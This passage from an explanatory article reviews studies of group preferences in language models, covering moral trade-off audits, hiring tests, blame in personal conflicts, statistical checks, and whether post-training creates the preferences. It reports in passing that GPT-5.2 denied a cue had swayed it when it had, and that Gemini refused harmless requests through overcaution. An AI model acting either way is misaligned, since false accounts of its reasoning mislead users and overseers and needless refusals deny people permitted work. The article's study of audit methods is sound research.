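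A single sentence can have a similar effect. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five families of models which of two groups they would prefer to save from death. The groups differed in sex, age, wealth, handedness or nationality (American or Nigerian). The researchers then added a short cue in favor of one group, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save its members. On average, the cues moved the models' choices by 15 percentage points, while repeating the original questions moved them by about 1 point.

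In 18% of the statistically significant shifts, the cue had the reverse of its intended effect. The share was 75% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. When asked afterward, GPT-5.2 usually identified the cue correctly and denied that it had made any difference. Reasoning reduced the influence of emotional appeals and of the user's stated preference by about two thirds on average, but it more than tripled the influence of examples in which earlier answers had favored one group.

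### A ranking of people, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, now applies a version of the method to newer models. The *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* shows how Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and others rank prominent people, companies and countries. The questions include which of two countries the model trusts more to be a force for good, and which of two people it would rather see gain influence.

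Every pair appears in both orders, and the model gives a brief reason before choosing, with its longer thinking mode turned off. The results appear as Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players, so a small preference cannot produce a headline claiming that the model would trade twenty lives for one.

The dashboard drops refusals instead of counting them as ties. If a model declines most comparisons between countries as unfair, its rating rests on the few it made, and it can look more opinionated than it is. The dashboard also collects only one answer per pair in each order, compared with ten in most of the original experiments. More importantly, it doesn't compare lives or rank people by race or sex, so it can't show whether Arctotherium's ratios persist in the models of 2026. Welcoming a country's influence is a judgment about its government and policies, and is compatible with valuing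 its citizens' lives as much as anyone's.

### Do the rankings predict decisions?

In Arctotherium's test, Claude Haiku 4.5's choices implied that one Black life was worth 12.5 white lives, but in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit the model favored Black-coded names by only 0.70 percentage points. The direction was the same in both tests, but a reader could not have guessed from the exchange rate alone how small the hiring gap was.

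Mazeika and colleagues argue that models act on their utilities. They asked open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Nostalgebraist objected that no painting was in danger and that the question reads like a questionnaire, so the test compares one set of hypothetical answers with another. Mazeika answered that an AI needn't believe a scenario is real for researchers to learn from its choices. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish what the model would do when the task is real.

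In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They first fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices about saving people of various religions and nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. The models, which included GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, were very consistent, and the utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

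Each model then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a given nationality, if the entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

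The test could detect a difference in effort. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, entries won 76.8% of the time. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

This is good evidence that the rankings don't work like human desires. It is weaker evidence about discrimination, because a loan officer can treat applicants unequally without working harder for any of them. The more relevant test for discrimination is whether the ranking affects a model's answers when its task is to choose or advise. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which the models' donation advice and refusals followed their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

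Models' choices in games also diverge from their stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then used them to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, when players no longer need to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. The size of the error for the partner's payoff varied by game and model.

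The test closest to real decisions about groups is a small pilot by Blandfort and colleagues, which used GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. In one scenario, the model had to recommend which of two queues of visa applicants an office should process first. One group had listed an Islamic cultural center as their affiliation and the other a Christian parish council. GPT-5.2 chose the Christian group 89% of the time. GPT-4o's low value for Christian lives might suggest the opposite result, but the models and the groups compared were different. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite preference in lending, where it favored minority religions.

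The preference was strong but easily changed. When the researchers added that the office had usually put the Christian group first, the model chose that group only 11% of the time.

In another scenario, buses could evacuate only one zone at a time from a wildfire. GPT-5.2 chose a public housing zone with 10 residents over a country club district with 25 in 86% of runs. People in public housing are less likely to own cars, which is a sensible reason to send them the bus, so the result doesn't necessarily show a preference for the poor that outweighs 15 additional people. The public housing zone also came first in the published prompt, and the researchers mention swapping the order only for the other scenarios, so some of the 86% may be a preference for the first option.

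In the third scenario, GPT-5.2 had to choose which patients an emergency room should treat first after a disaster. It chose patients who arrived by private ambulance from a residential community over those who walked from a bus station 53% of the time. When the prompt included the head of emergency medicine's preference for the ambulance patients, the model chose them 12% of the time.

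## What should be ruled out before a gap is called a group preference?

A gap shows that changing the cue changed the model's decisions, but not why. A model that approves more women may be penalizing men. It may be reacting to something else the names suggest, drawing a conclusion about ability, or responding to a different person in the case. Each possibility can be checked separately, and an auditor who skips these checks should report only that a gap exists.

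### Bonus or penalty?

Suppose a model approves 53% of applications under a woman's name and 50% of the same applications under a man's. To interpret the difference, the auditor needs a third version with no sign of gender, known as a neutral arm. These invented results all have the same gap of 3 percentage points in favor of women:

| Approval rate with no cue | Effect of a woman's name | Effect of a man's name | Reading |
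|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3 | 0 | Bonus for women |
| 53% | 0 | −3 | Penalty for men |
| 51.5% | +1.5 | −1.5 | Some of each |
| 56% | −3 | −6 | Penalty for any sign of gender, larger for men |

The last row is a real possibility. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that some models penalized candidates whenever a resume carried a demographic signal.

In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 300 real resumes from healthcare, finance and construction and made three versions of each, adding "Gender: Female", "Gender: Male" or, for a neutral version, nothing. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three scores for each resume. The woman's version ranked higher than the man's on average for all ten models, and for seven the difference was statistically significant in at least one industry. When the two ranked differently, the most common patterns were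 the man's version ranking below the other two and the woman's version ranking above the other two. The audit therefore found penalties for men on some resumes and bonuses for women on others, which a test without the neutral version would have merged into one gap.

A truly neutral arm is hard to build. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) found that deleting the gender field from candidates' profiles shrank the preference for women but did not remove it, probably because the names still signaled gender. Deleting the name as well makes an application look odd, and the model might react to that or default to one gender. The neutral arm is also noisy. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), one of the nine fairness measures gave a borderline warning for the neutral resumes themselves. Running the neutral version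 twice would show how much results differ without any cue.

A gap may also depend on the type of decision. In Rozado's report, most models chose women slightly more often for promotions, university places and loans, but were close to parity for layoffs, evictions and blame for failed projects. If the models generally preferred women, they should also have chosen them less often for layoffs.

The distinction between a bonus and a penalty matters less when places are limited. If an employer interviews only the top ten candidates, extra points for women push men off the list just as lost points for men would.

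### What a name signals besides race and gender

A name can suggest a person's class, age and background, so a gap between two sets of names may not be about race or gender. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, illustrates this with two names from New York birth records. About 92% of boys named DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers, but only 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'.

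Gaddis asked 7,881 people which race they associated with a range of first names. They were less likely to recognize names as Black if the names, such as Jalen or Nia, were commonly given by highly educated Black mothers than if they were commonly given by less educated Black mothers, such as the names DaShawn or Tanisha. Fewer than one in five of the earlier name-based audits that Gaddis reviewed had tested how people perceived the names they used.

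Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people for *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*. On average, people assumed that someone with a typically Black name had less education and a lower income than someone with a typically White one. Black names still suggested a lower class when the researchers stated the person's education, though the difference was much smaller for graduates of Ivy League universities. Putting the same degree on both resumes therefore doesn't fully remove the difference in perceived class.

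It is less clear that the class signal in names affects decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from the names. For language models, the signal could distort a gap in either direction. If a model marks down applicants who seem poor, the gap would understate a preference for Black applicants. If it favors applicants who seem poor, the gap could look like a racial preference when there is none.

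Crabtree and Chykina (2018) show in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* that the chance that a surname belongs to a Black person depends on the racial makeup of the surrounding area, so the address on a resume also affects how strongly the surname signals race. Names can suggest age as well, because they go in and out of fashion. Barbara sounds older than Madeline, and all ten models in Bone and colleagues' audit called back older applicants less often. A set of old-fashioned men's names could therefore produce a gap in favor of women even if the model had no gender preference.

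Using several names per group reduces the influence of any one name. Suppose the approval rates for names within each group vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one name per group, this variation alone gives the gap a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, however many resumes the auditor tests. With 20 names per group, it falls to 2.8/√20, or about 0.6 points.

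Averaging across names removes the quirks of single names but not a signal that most names in a group share, such as social class. An auditor can control for class by choosing Black and White names that people rate as similar in class, or test its effect by comparing names of the same race that differ in perceived class, such as DaQuan and Jabari. However, people recognize higher-class Black names as Black less often, so if the gap is smaller for Jabari, the model may be responding to class, or the name may not have signaled race clearly enough. JobFair avoided names for these reasons and used explicit gender labels, but few real resumes contain such a label, and it may make the purpose of the test more obvious.

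### An inference about ability

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, the employer prefers one group to another. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described in the early 1970s, the employer lacks information about an individual and relies on beliefs about the individual's group instead.

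A simple version of statistical discrimination is

estimated ability = w × credentials + (1 − w) × group average

where w is the weight on the person's own record. Suppose two applicants both have credentials worth 80, but the employer believes that their groups average 70 and 74. If w is 0.5, the estimates are 75 and 77. If a fuller resume raises w to 0.9, they are 79 and 79.4. The difference shrinks as information about the individual grows.

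A model might also favor a disadvantaged group because it infers greater ability from the same credentials. If credentials reflect ability minus the obstacles a person faced, then of two people with equal credentials, the one who faced more obstacles has more ability. An applicant with credentials of 80 who lost 5 points to obstacles would have an ability of 85. But a model that assumes the applicant got extra help would mark the same credentials down. We can't predict from theory alone which way the inference will go, and post-training may also change how much weight a model gives to credentials.

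Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to tell taste from inference by changing the amount of information. They cut each resume to roughly 10%, 40% and 60% of its content and fitted the equation

D = α + β ln(I)

where D is the man's rank minus the woman's and I is the number of words. A positive D means the woman ranked better. If β is zero, the difference does not depend on the amount of information, which the researchers read as taste. They found a significant β for only two models, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet. The method can detect inference in at least some cases, since GPT-4o's response to how far an applicant lived from work, or whether they had a job the year before, clearly varied with the length of the resume.

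For Claude 3 Sonnet, β was −0.066, so men did worse when the resume was short. The researchers treat α, which was 0.553, as the taste-based part of the difference, which doesn't depend on length. But α is the predicted difference for a one-word resume, where ln(I) is zero. At 700 words, the equation gives 0.553 − 0.066 × 6.55, or about 0.12. The researchers also report a taste-based bias against women in Llama 3 8B because its α was −0.165, but with its β of 0.038, the equation gives about +0.08 at 700 words, slightly in favor of women.

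The test also works poorly for the inference about obstacles. A longer resume may not weaken that inference, because a model could reason that every extra achievement was harder to earn. A better check would add information about the obstacles, such as a statement that both applicants grew up in similar circumstances, or give both the same score on a work test. If the gap then disappears, the model was probably making an inference.

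No test of this kind shows whether an inference is *accurate*. That requires outcome data, such as records of how well people with similar resumes later performed. Some standard fairness measures require outcome data too. Equal opportunity, one of the nine that Yashwant and colleagues computed, compares selection rates among people who are truly qualified, and an invented applicant has no job performance to check. An employer's own records help, but they cover only the people it hired. If the employer held women to a higher standard, the women it hired would outperform the men it hired even if female applicants were no better than male applicants.

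### Another person in the case

Many decisions involve more than one person, so a gap may come from the model's response to someone other than the person being judged. The most detailed work on this is in research on personal conflicts.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which the narrator describes their own bad behavior and asks for advice. In one, the narrator runs an apiary with a partner and has diverted the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. Language models wrote the scenarios with placeholders instead of people, and other models checked them for hints of gender. The researchers added the genders only at the end. The ten models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, were harsher toward men:

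| Average difference | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Full blame on the narrator | 23 points higher for men | 6 points higher for men |
| Instruction or accusation in the reply | 14 points higher for men | 9 points higher for men |
| Empathy toward the narrator | 9 points higher for women | 4 points higher for women |
| Severity, 1 to 5 | 0.40 higher for men | 0.04 higher for men |

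Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies and may share the bias. But GPT-5.4 found a difference in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, and human annotators, who did not know the narrator's gender, agreed with Gemini on 76% to 83%, depending on the measure.

A more serious problem with the intimate conflicts is that both genders change at once, from a man with a girlfriend to a woman with a boyfriend. The 23-point gap could therefore reflect harshness toward men, protectiveness toward women, or both. In the public conflicts only the narrator's gender changes, so the 6-point gap is better evidence of harshness toward men. Subtracting 6 from 23 would not isolate the effect of the partner's gender, because the two sets describe different kinds of conflict.

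The models might also assume that a man's misconduct toward a woman is more physically dangerous. The evidence is mixed. The severity gap was largest in conflicts involving minor violence, which fits this explanation, but the gap in full blame was smallest there, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26.

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separately varied the gender of the narrator and the other party in 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male and female, and four models decided whether the narrator was to blame.

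| Model | Odds of blame if the narrator is a woman | Odds of blame if the other person is a woman | Swaps that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled) | × 0.74 | × 3.5 | 6.3% |
| Qwen-32B | × 0.91 | × 2.7 | 19.1% |
| Llama-70B | × 0.48 | × 8.1 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | × 9.2 | 10.7% |

The models were more lenient toward female narrators, but the gender of the other person mattered much more. In its intimate conflicts, GAMA-Bench compares a man who wrongs a woman with a woman who wrongs a man. For GPT-5 mini, the odds of blame in that comparison would be about 14 times as high for the man (9.2/0.65). On the logarithmic scale, the other person's gender accounts for 84% of this effect (74% to 92% across the four models). This is only a rough guide because the two studies used different models and tasks, but it suggests that "harsher on men" is an incomplete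 description of the 23-point gap.

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the change in verdicts. After subtracting the swaps that went against women, the net shift in their favor was only 1.7% to 5.2% of comparisons. The models judged most narrators to be clearly not at fault, and raising a 0.5% chance of blame ninefold still leaves it below 5%.

Changing one partner's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex. In one example, a man refuses to move near his partner's university. All four models sided with him when the partner was a boyfriend, and three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts with no romantic relationship. Making the other party female still raised every model's odds of blaming the poster by a factor of about 2 to 4, but the romantic posts had accounted for much of the largest effects.

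These results could mean that the models give extra weight to harm when the victim is a woman, or that they give less weight to it when the victim is a man. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations, because neither compared a gendered victim with one of unstated gender while keeping the rest of the conflict the same.

Other studies find that the affected person's gender matters, but its effect varies. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026), Prama, Fudolig and colleagues swapped the genders in 475 Reddit posts about relationships. Llama 4's detection rate for partner violence was 31% when the victim was a man and the perpetrator a woman, 9 percentage points lower than when both were women.

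Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale where 7 means "strongly agree", Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.00 for abusing a man and 1.48 for abusing a woman, but it averaged 7.00 for torturing either one. That looks more like a reaction to the phrase "abuse a woman" than a general preference for protecting women.

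Auditors can check this by varying the gender of each person in the case independently and including versions that leave each person's gender unstated. The same check applies to hiring, where a resume may name a manager or a referee.

### Statistical checks and careful wording

An auditor should decide before the test which gap to look for and how to analyze it. An auditor who sees that women are ahead and only then decides to test for an advantage to women halves the p-value, for example from 0.08 to 0.04. The choice of analysis can matter even more. In the first version of *JobFair*, many of the gaps in ranks were statistically significant, but none of the gaps in raw scores were. The final version used a different test on the scores and reported results very similar to those for ranks.

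Audits that test many models, groups and tasks also need to correct for false alarms. Sharma and colleagues ran McNemar's test on each comparison and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that limit, the third with three times, and so on. With 20 tests, the first three limits are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so p-values of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 would all pass. Bonferroni's correction applies the 0.0025 limit to every test, so only the first would pass. With Benjamini–Hochberg, about 5% of the reported findings may be false on average. Si and colleagues report uncorrected p-values for 80 tests, but all 80 were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

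A claim of *no* bias needs a different test from a claim of bias. JobFair describes eight models as free of statistical discrimination because their p-values were above 0.0005, the threshold after correcting for 100 tests. Such a strict threshold reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss, so a p-value above it is weak evidence of no effect.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equal treatment. The auditor first chooses a margin, such as 1 percentage point, and claims equal treatment only if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. (This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.) In an invented audit of 300 pairs, 16 discordant pairs favor women and 14 favor men. The gap is 0.7 points and not significant, but the 90% interval runs from 2.3 points in favor of men to 3.7 in favor of women, so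 the audit establishes neither a gap nor equal treatment. GPT-5.4-mini's race result in Gao and colleagues' much larger audit would pass with a 1-point margin, because the 90% interval calculated from it runs from about 0.2 points in favor of White-coded names to 0.4 in favor of Black-coded names.

Passing a bias audit means little if the model gives everyone the same answer. Of the models that Bolzoni and Capraro tested, two strongly rejected every act of violence and one strongly approved of every one. *Fairness Is Not Enough* found that several models with little apparent bias could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience. An auditor can check for this by removing an essential qualification from some resumes and seeing whether the scores fall.

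Finally, auditors should report the results of all their probes together, including those that showed no gap, because the size of a gap can differ greatly from one probe to another. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes another study of relationship conflicts in which men received only 0.16 more points of fault on a scale from 0 to 7.

For the audit at the start of this section, a careful report might read:

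> The model approved 2,000 invented applications 3.0 percentage points more often under women's names than under men's (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.2, 20 names per group). It approved applications without a name at close to the men's rate, which suggests a bonus for women rather than a penalty for men. When the model scored the same applications from 1 to 10, we found no clear difference. We did not test whether the model was inferring ability from gender.

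Saying "The model discriminates against men" would overstate the result. It describes an apparent bonus for women as a penalty for men, leaves out the probe that showed no clear difference, and generalizes from invented job applications to everything the model does.

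## Does safety tuning cause the preference?

Post-training seems to strengthen preferences for women and Black people, at least when a prompt states gender and race outright. But many pre-trained models already favor the same groups, and there is little evidence that safety data in particular is responsible.

The overcorrection hypothesis claims that post-training produces the preference and that it does so by overshooting an aim of equal treatment. Post-training could produce the preference without overshooting. Training a model to follow instructions might strengthen a tendency it had already learned from ordinary text. The example answers might be written to favor disadvantaged groups, or the annotators might hold the preference themselves.

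### Ten models before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested 20 tuned models (those that have gone through post-training) and 9 pre-trained ones on hiring for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates, using government data on the skills, education and experience the job requires. Each resume included a block of personal information stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status, and the resumes covered all eight combinations. The model read two resumes and answered "1" or "2" to choose between them. Each model made 70,800 choices.

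Unlike in a paired audit, the two candidates also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

ln(odds of choosing A over B) = sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

Each qualification and each group trait has its own weight, and so does the order of the resumes. In the tuned models, being a woman had a weight of 0.119 and a year of education had a weight of 0.122, so being a woman helped about as much as one more year of education. Between a woman and an otherwise identical man, a weight of 0.119 gives the woman odds of e^0.119, or about 1.13 to 1, so she would be chosen about 53% of the time.

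The next table converts the weights into percentages. The human figures come from a meta-analysis of 169 field experiments in several countries.

| Group | Pre-trained models | Tuned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 2.6% more often | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black candidates, compared with White | 1.9% more often | 8% more often | 32% less often |
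| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 3.4% less often | 6% less often | 41% less often |

Every tuned model favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates. For disability, the direction varied by model.

The figures in the human column depend on which experiments one uses. Kline and colleagues' large American experiment implies about 9% fewer callbacks for Black applicants, rather than 32%, and an American experiment on disability found 26% fewer expressions of interest, rather than 41%. The human figures also count callbacks, whereas the models had to pick one of two people, which can magnify a slight preference. The finding that humans and models favor opposite groups on race is therefore more reliable than any comparison of how strongly they do so.

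Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of post-training by comparing ten of the tuned models with pre-trained versions of the same architecture. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and it worsened the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the starting effects were tiny.

### Do tuned models respond more to everything?

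The pre-trained models also barely responded to qualifications. Their choices were so close to random that the regression explained essentially none of the variation. Post-training raised the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Here are the weights in the ten matched pairs:

| | Before post-training | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
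| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| General skills | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Grade average | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Training a model to follow instructions could produce most of this pattern, even if the training data never mentioned women or Black people. A pre-trained model often continues a text without treating it as a task. If it picks "1" or "2" at random most of the time, its measured weights on all attributes, including gender, shrink toward zero. Learning to follow instructions would then enlarge all of these weights by a similar factor.

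If post-training had multiplied the weights for women and Black candidates by the same factor as the weight for one of the qualifications, they would have grown 57% to 89% as much as they did, depending on the qualification. The remaining growth may only reflect uncertainty in the estimates. The starting weight for women has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.017 to 0.034, so post-training could have multiplied it by anywhere from about 4 to 7, a range that includes the factors for education, experience and general skills.

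The effects can also be measured in years of education. Being a woman was worth 1.2 years before post-training and 1.3 after, while being Black was worth 0.9 years before and 1.0 after.

The disability result changes more. Post-training more than doubled the penalty, as Wang and colleagues emphasize, but the models' responses to qualifications grew by a larger factor, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 1.6 years of education to 0.9.

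Ordinary instruction tuning could have much the same effect as safety tuning, which weakens the case for blaming the safety data. The gaps can still do harm, because a preference too weak to matter in a pre-trained model can affect real applicants once the model follows instructions more closely.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a similar sharpening in trivial choices. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, they asked models to make arbitrary choices on 4,442 topics, such as naming a random butterfly or number. They counted a model as biased on a topic if it gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 tries. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was biased on 17.8% of topics before post-training and 51.5% after, and at an intermediate stage it chose the monarch every time it was asked for a butterfly.

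Nobody trains a model to favor monarchs over other butterflies, so a preference can grow without anyone deliberately correcting the model. Most of the growth was in preferences that disappeared when Vo and colleagues put the question in a different everyday setting. The preferences that remained were more likely to match the pre-trained model's preferred answer. Vo and colleagues did not test whether group preferences behave the same way. If so, the group preferences that persist across many probes would be the least likely to come from post-training.

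### A weaker effect with names

Bone and colleagues also compared ten models with their pre-trained versions, but they signaled race and gender only through names. Post-training shifted callbacks by 1.5 percentage points in favor of Black applicants and by 1.1 points in favor of women.

Nearly all of the shift on race came from two models, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. Before post-training, they disfavored Black names by 7.1 and 6.5 points. Afterward, Gemma 3 disfavored them by 0.2 points and Granite 4 favored them by 1.0. Without these two models, the average shift on race is close to zero. The shift on gender also depends heavily on one model, Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without it, the shift is 0.5 points but still statistically significant.

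The pre-trained models already favored women by an average of 2.0 points, so post-training multiplied that preference by about 1.6. The average weight on how well a person's skills matched the vacancy grew by a factor of about 2.3 across the same ten models, so gender did not gain importance relative to qualifications by this measure either. The share of variation in callbacks explained by measures of fit with the vacancy rose from 9.3% before post-training to 16.5% after, while the share explained by race, gender and age together barely changed.

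Olmo 3 allows a closer look, because the Allen Institute publishes its training data and a saved version of the model after each stage. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practices on tasks whose answers a program can check. Bone and colleagues tested the larger, 32-billion-parameter version at each point:

| Stage | Black names | Women | Applicants over 40 |
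|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | +2.0 | +2.6 | −5.1 |
| After example answers | −0.4 (unclear) | +2.6 | −10.1 |
| After better and worse answers | −0.2 (unclear) | +2.3 | −9.4 |
| After checkable tasks | −0.1 (unclear) | +2.4 | −9.3 |

The figures are percentage-point differences in callbacks, and a plus sign means the model favored the group. In this model, post-training removed a preference for Black names and left the preference for women almost unchanged.

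The way the trait was signaled may explain why these results are so much weaker than those of Wang and colleagues, who stated each trait outright. Claude 2.0's preference for Black people also shrank when only a name signaled race. Safety examples presumably tend to mention groups explicitly, so a model might apply what it learned from them mainly to resumes that do the same. If so, the large increases are a poor guide to how models treat ordinary resumes, which rarely state the applicant's race.

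The smaller Olmo 3 shows a clearer effect on a different task. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) had each saved version write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't give the worker's gender. The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers as before post-training, 2.77 times as high after the next stage and 3.14 times as high at the end. The confidence intervals for the three stages overlap widely, so only the first increase is clear.

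Part of that jump could come from the prompts, because the researchers gave the pre-trained model the opening of a story to continue and gave the tuned versions an instruction. Imagining a woman in a job is also different from preferring to hire a woman for it. But the model did not just copy the gender balance of its training examples. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men in the example answers, and the passages that mentioned the 15 occupations mostly referred to men.

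### Does training overshoot equal treatment?

If post-training overshot, a model should start out disfavoring a group and end up favoring it. This rarely happens in the available comparisons. On average, the pre-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested already favored women and Black candidates. None of Bone and colleagues' ten pre-trained models clearly favored men. Only two of the ten, Granite 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, went from clearly disfavoring Black names to clearly favoring them, and both ended with a preference of only about one point. Gemma 3 started with the largest bias against Black names and ended close to neutral, as one would expect from a successful correction.

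Gadhia and colleagues similarly found that, before any post-training, the small Olmo 3 model portrayed workers as women more often than women's real share of the American workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations.

A looser version of the hypothesis is still plausible. Developers may overcorrect by training against a prejudice that a modern pre-trained model barely has, which would create a preference for historically disadvantaged groups.

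The data on occupations offer a partial test. If models had learned to compensate for women's scarcity in some jobs, post-training should have increased women's advantage most in those jobs. Wang and colleagues' estimate has the predicted sign, but it is smaller than its standard error. The advantage did grow more in higher-paid occupations. That could be a response to women's underrepresentation in well-paid work, but a general preference for women that happens to be stronger for professional jobs would produce the same pattern.

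Post-training also does not push models away from stereotypes on every test. *CrowS-Pairs* measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences, and a score of 0.5 means that it prefers each kind equally often. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the smallest Olmo 2 model scored 0.591 after training on example answers, 0.599 after learning from better and worse answers, and about 0.594 later in training. All three scores are above 0.5, so the model still preferred the stereotypical sentences, and the later stages made almost no difference.

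### Kinder answers than people give

Surveys provide better evidence that post-training can push a model past a human baseline. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, had 18 models answer questions from large social surveys while playing people with particular backgrounds, then compared their answers with those of real respondents. The models leaned toward the kinder, safer or more socially approved option, averaging 0.527 on a scale where 0.5 means no lean compared with people. The lean was strongest on questions about avoiding harm and those where people like to look good.

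The researchers also compared five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. The bias grew in four of them, most in the largest, and shrank slightly in the fifth. They then told three tuned models to play selfish people who tolerated harm. On questions about harm, helping others and social approval, the models' answers were still at least as benevolent as the average real person's.

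This could contribute to the hiring results if a model treats choosing the disadvantaged candidate as the kind or approved choice. But Li and colleagues measured how kind the answers were, not whether the models treated groups differently, and a model could become kinder to everyone without favoring any group. Their finding also concerns post-training as a whole, so it has the same limitation as the hiring comparisons.

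### The Gemini images

Google has publicly acknowledged one case of overcompensation. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, after some of the images turned out to be historically inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always produce players of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. According to Raghavan, these two problems led the model to "overcompensate in some cases".

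The Gemini case shows that a bias correction can go wrong at a major developer and still reach the public. That correction was meant to add variety to pictures, not to ensure equal treatment in decisions, and it went wrong mainly because Google applied a reasonable rule to requests where it didn't belong. Something similar could happen in hiring if a model learned from conversations about prejudice to speak up for a group, then favored that group when ranking resumes. The Gemini case makes this explanation more plausible, but it is not evidence that the explanation is true of any particular hiring model.

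### When the model does not register race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao et al., 2025) found that post-training can reduce one bias while strengthening another. The study tested Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, with two kinds of questions about the same stereotypes. When asked whether it agreed with a link such as the one between "black" and "revolver", the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before post-training and 8.1% after. When asked to pair the words itself, it linked "black" with negative traits, guilt or weapons 64.1% of the time before and 91.4% after, where 50% would be neutral.

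The researchers think the tuned model read "black" and "white" as colors in the pairing task, so the task didn't trigger its safeguards about race. When they added a word that made the color meaning explicit, the share of biased responses was nearly the same, at 93.6%. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the activations for the two words with activations from a text that was plainly about race. This reduced the biased share from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports their explanation, though a large bias remained.

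Once the tuned model detects race, it links Black names with the bad words 38.5% of the time, which is less often than chance, as overcorrection would predict. Whether training overshot depends on how the pre-trained model treated the same names, because a model that already leaned this way would have had no bias against Black names to correct. The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% need not reflect a new prejudice either, since the pre-trained model already leaned in that direction and the lean grew stronger, much as the preferences about butterflies did.

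### Do credentials count for more?

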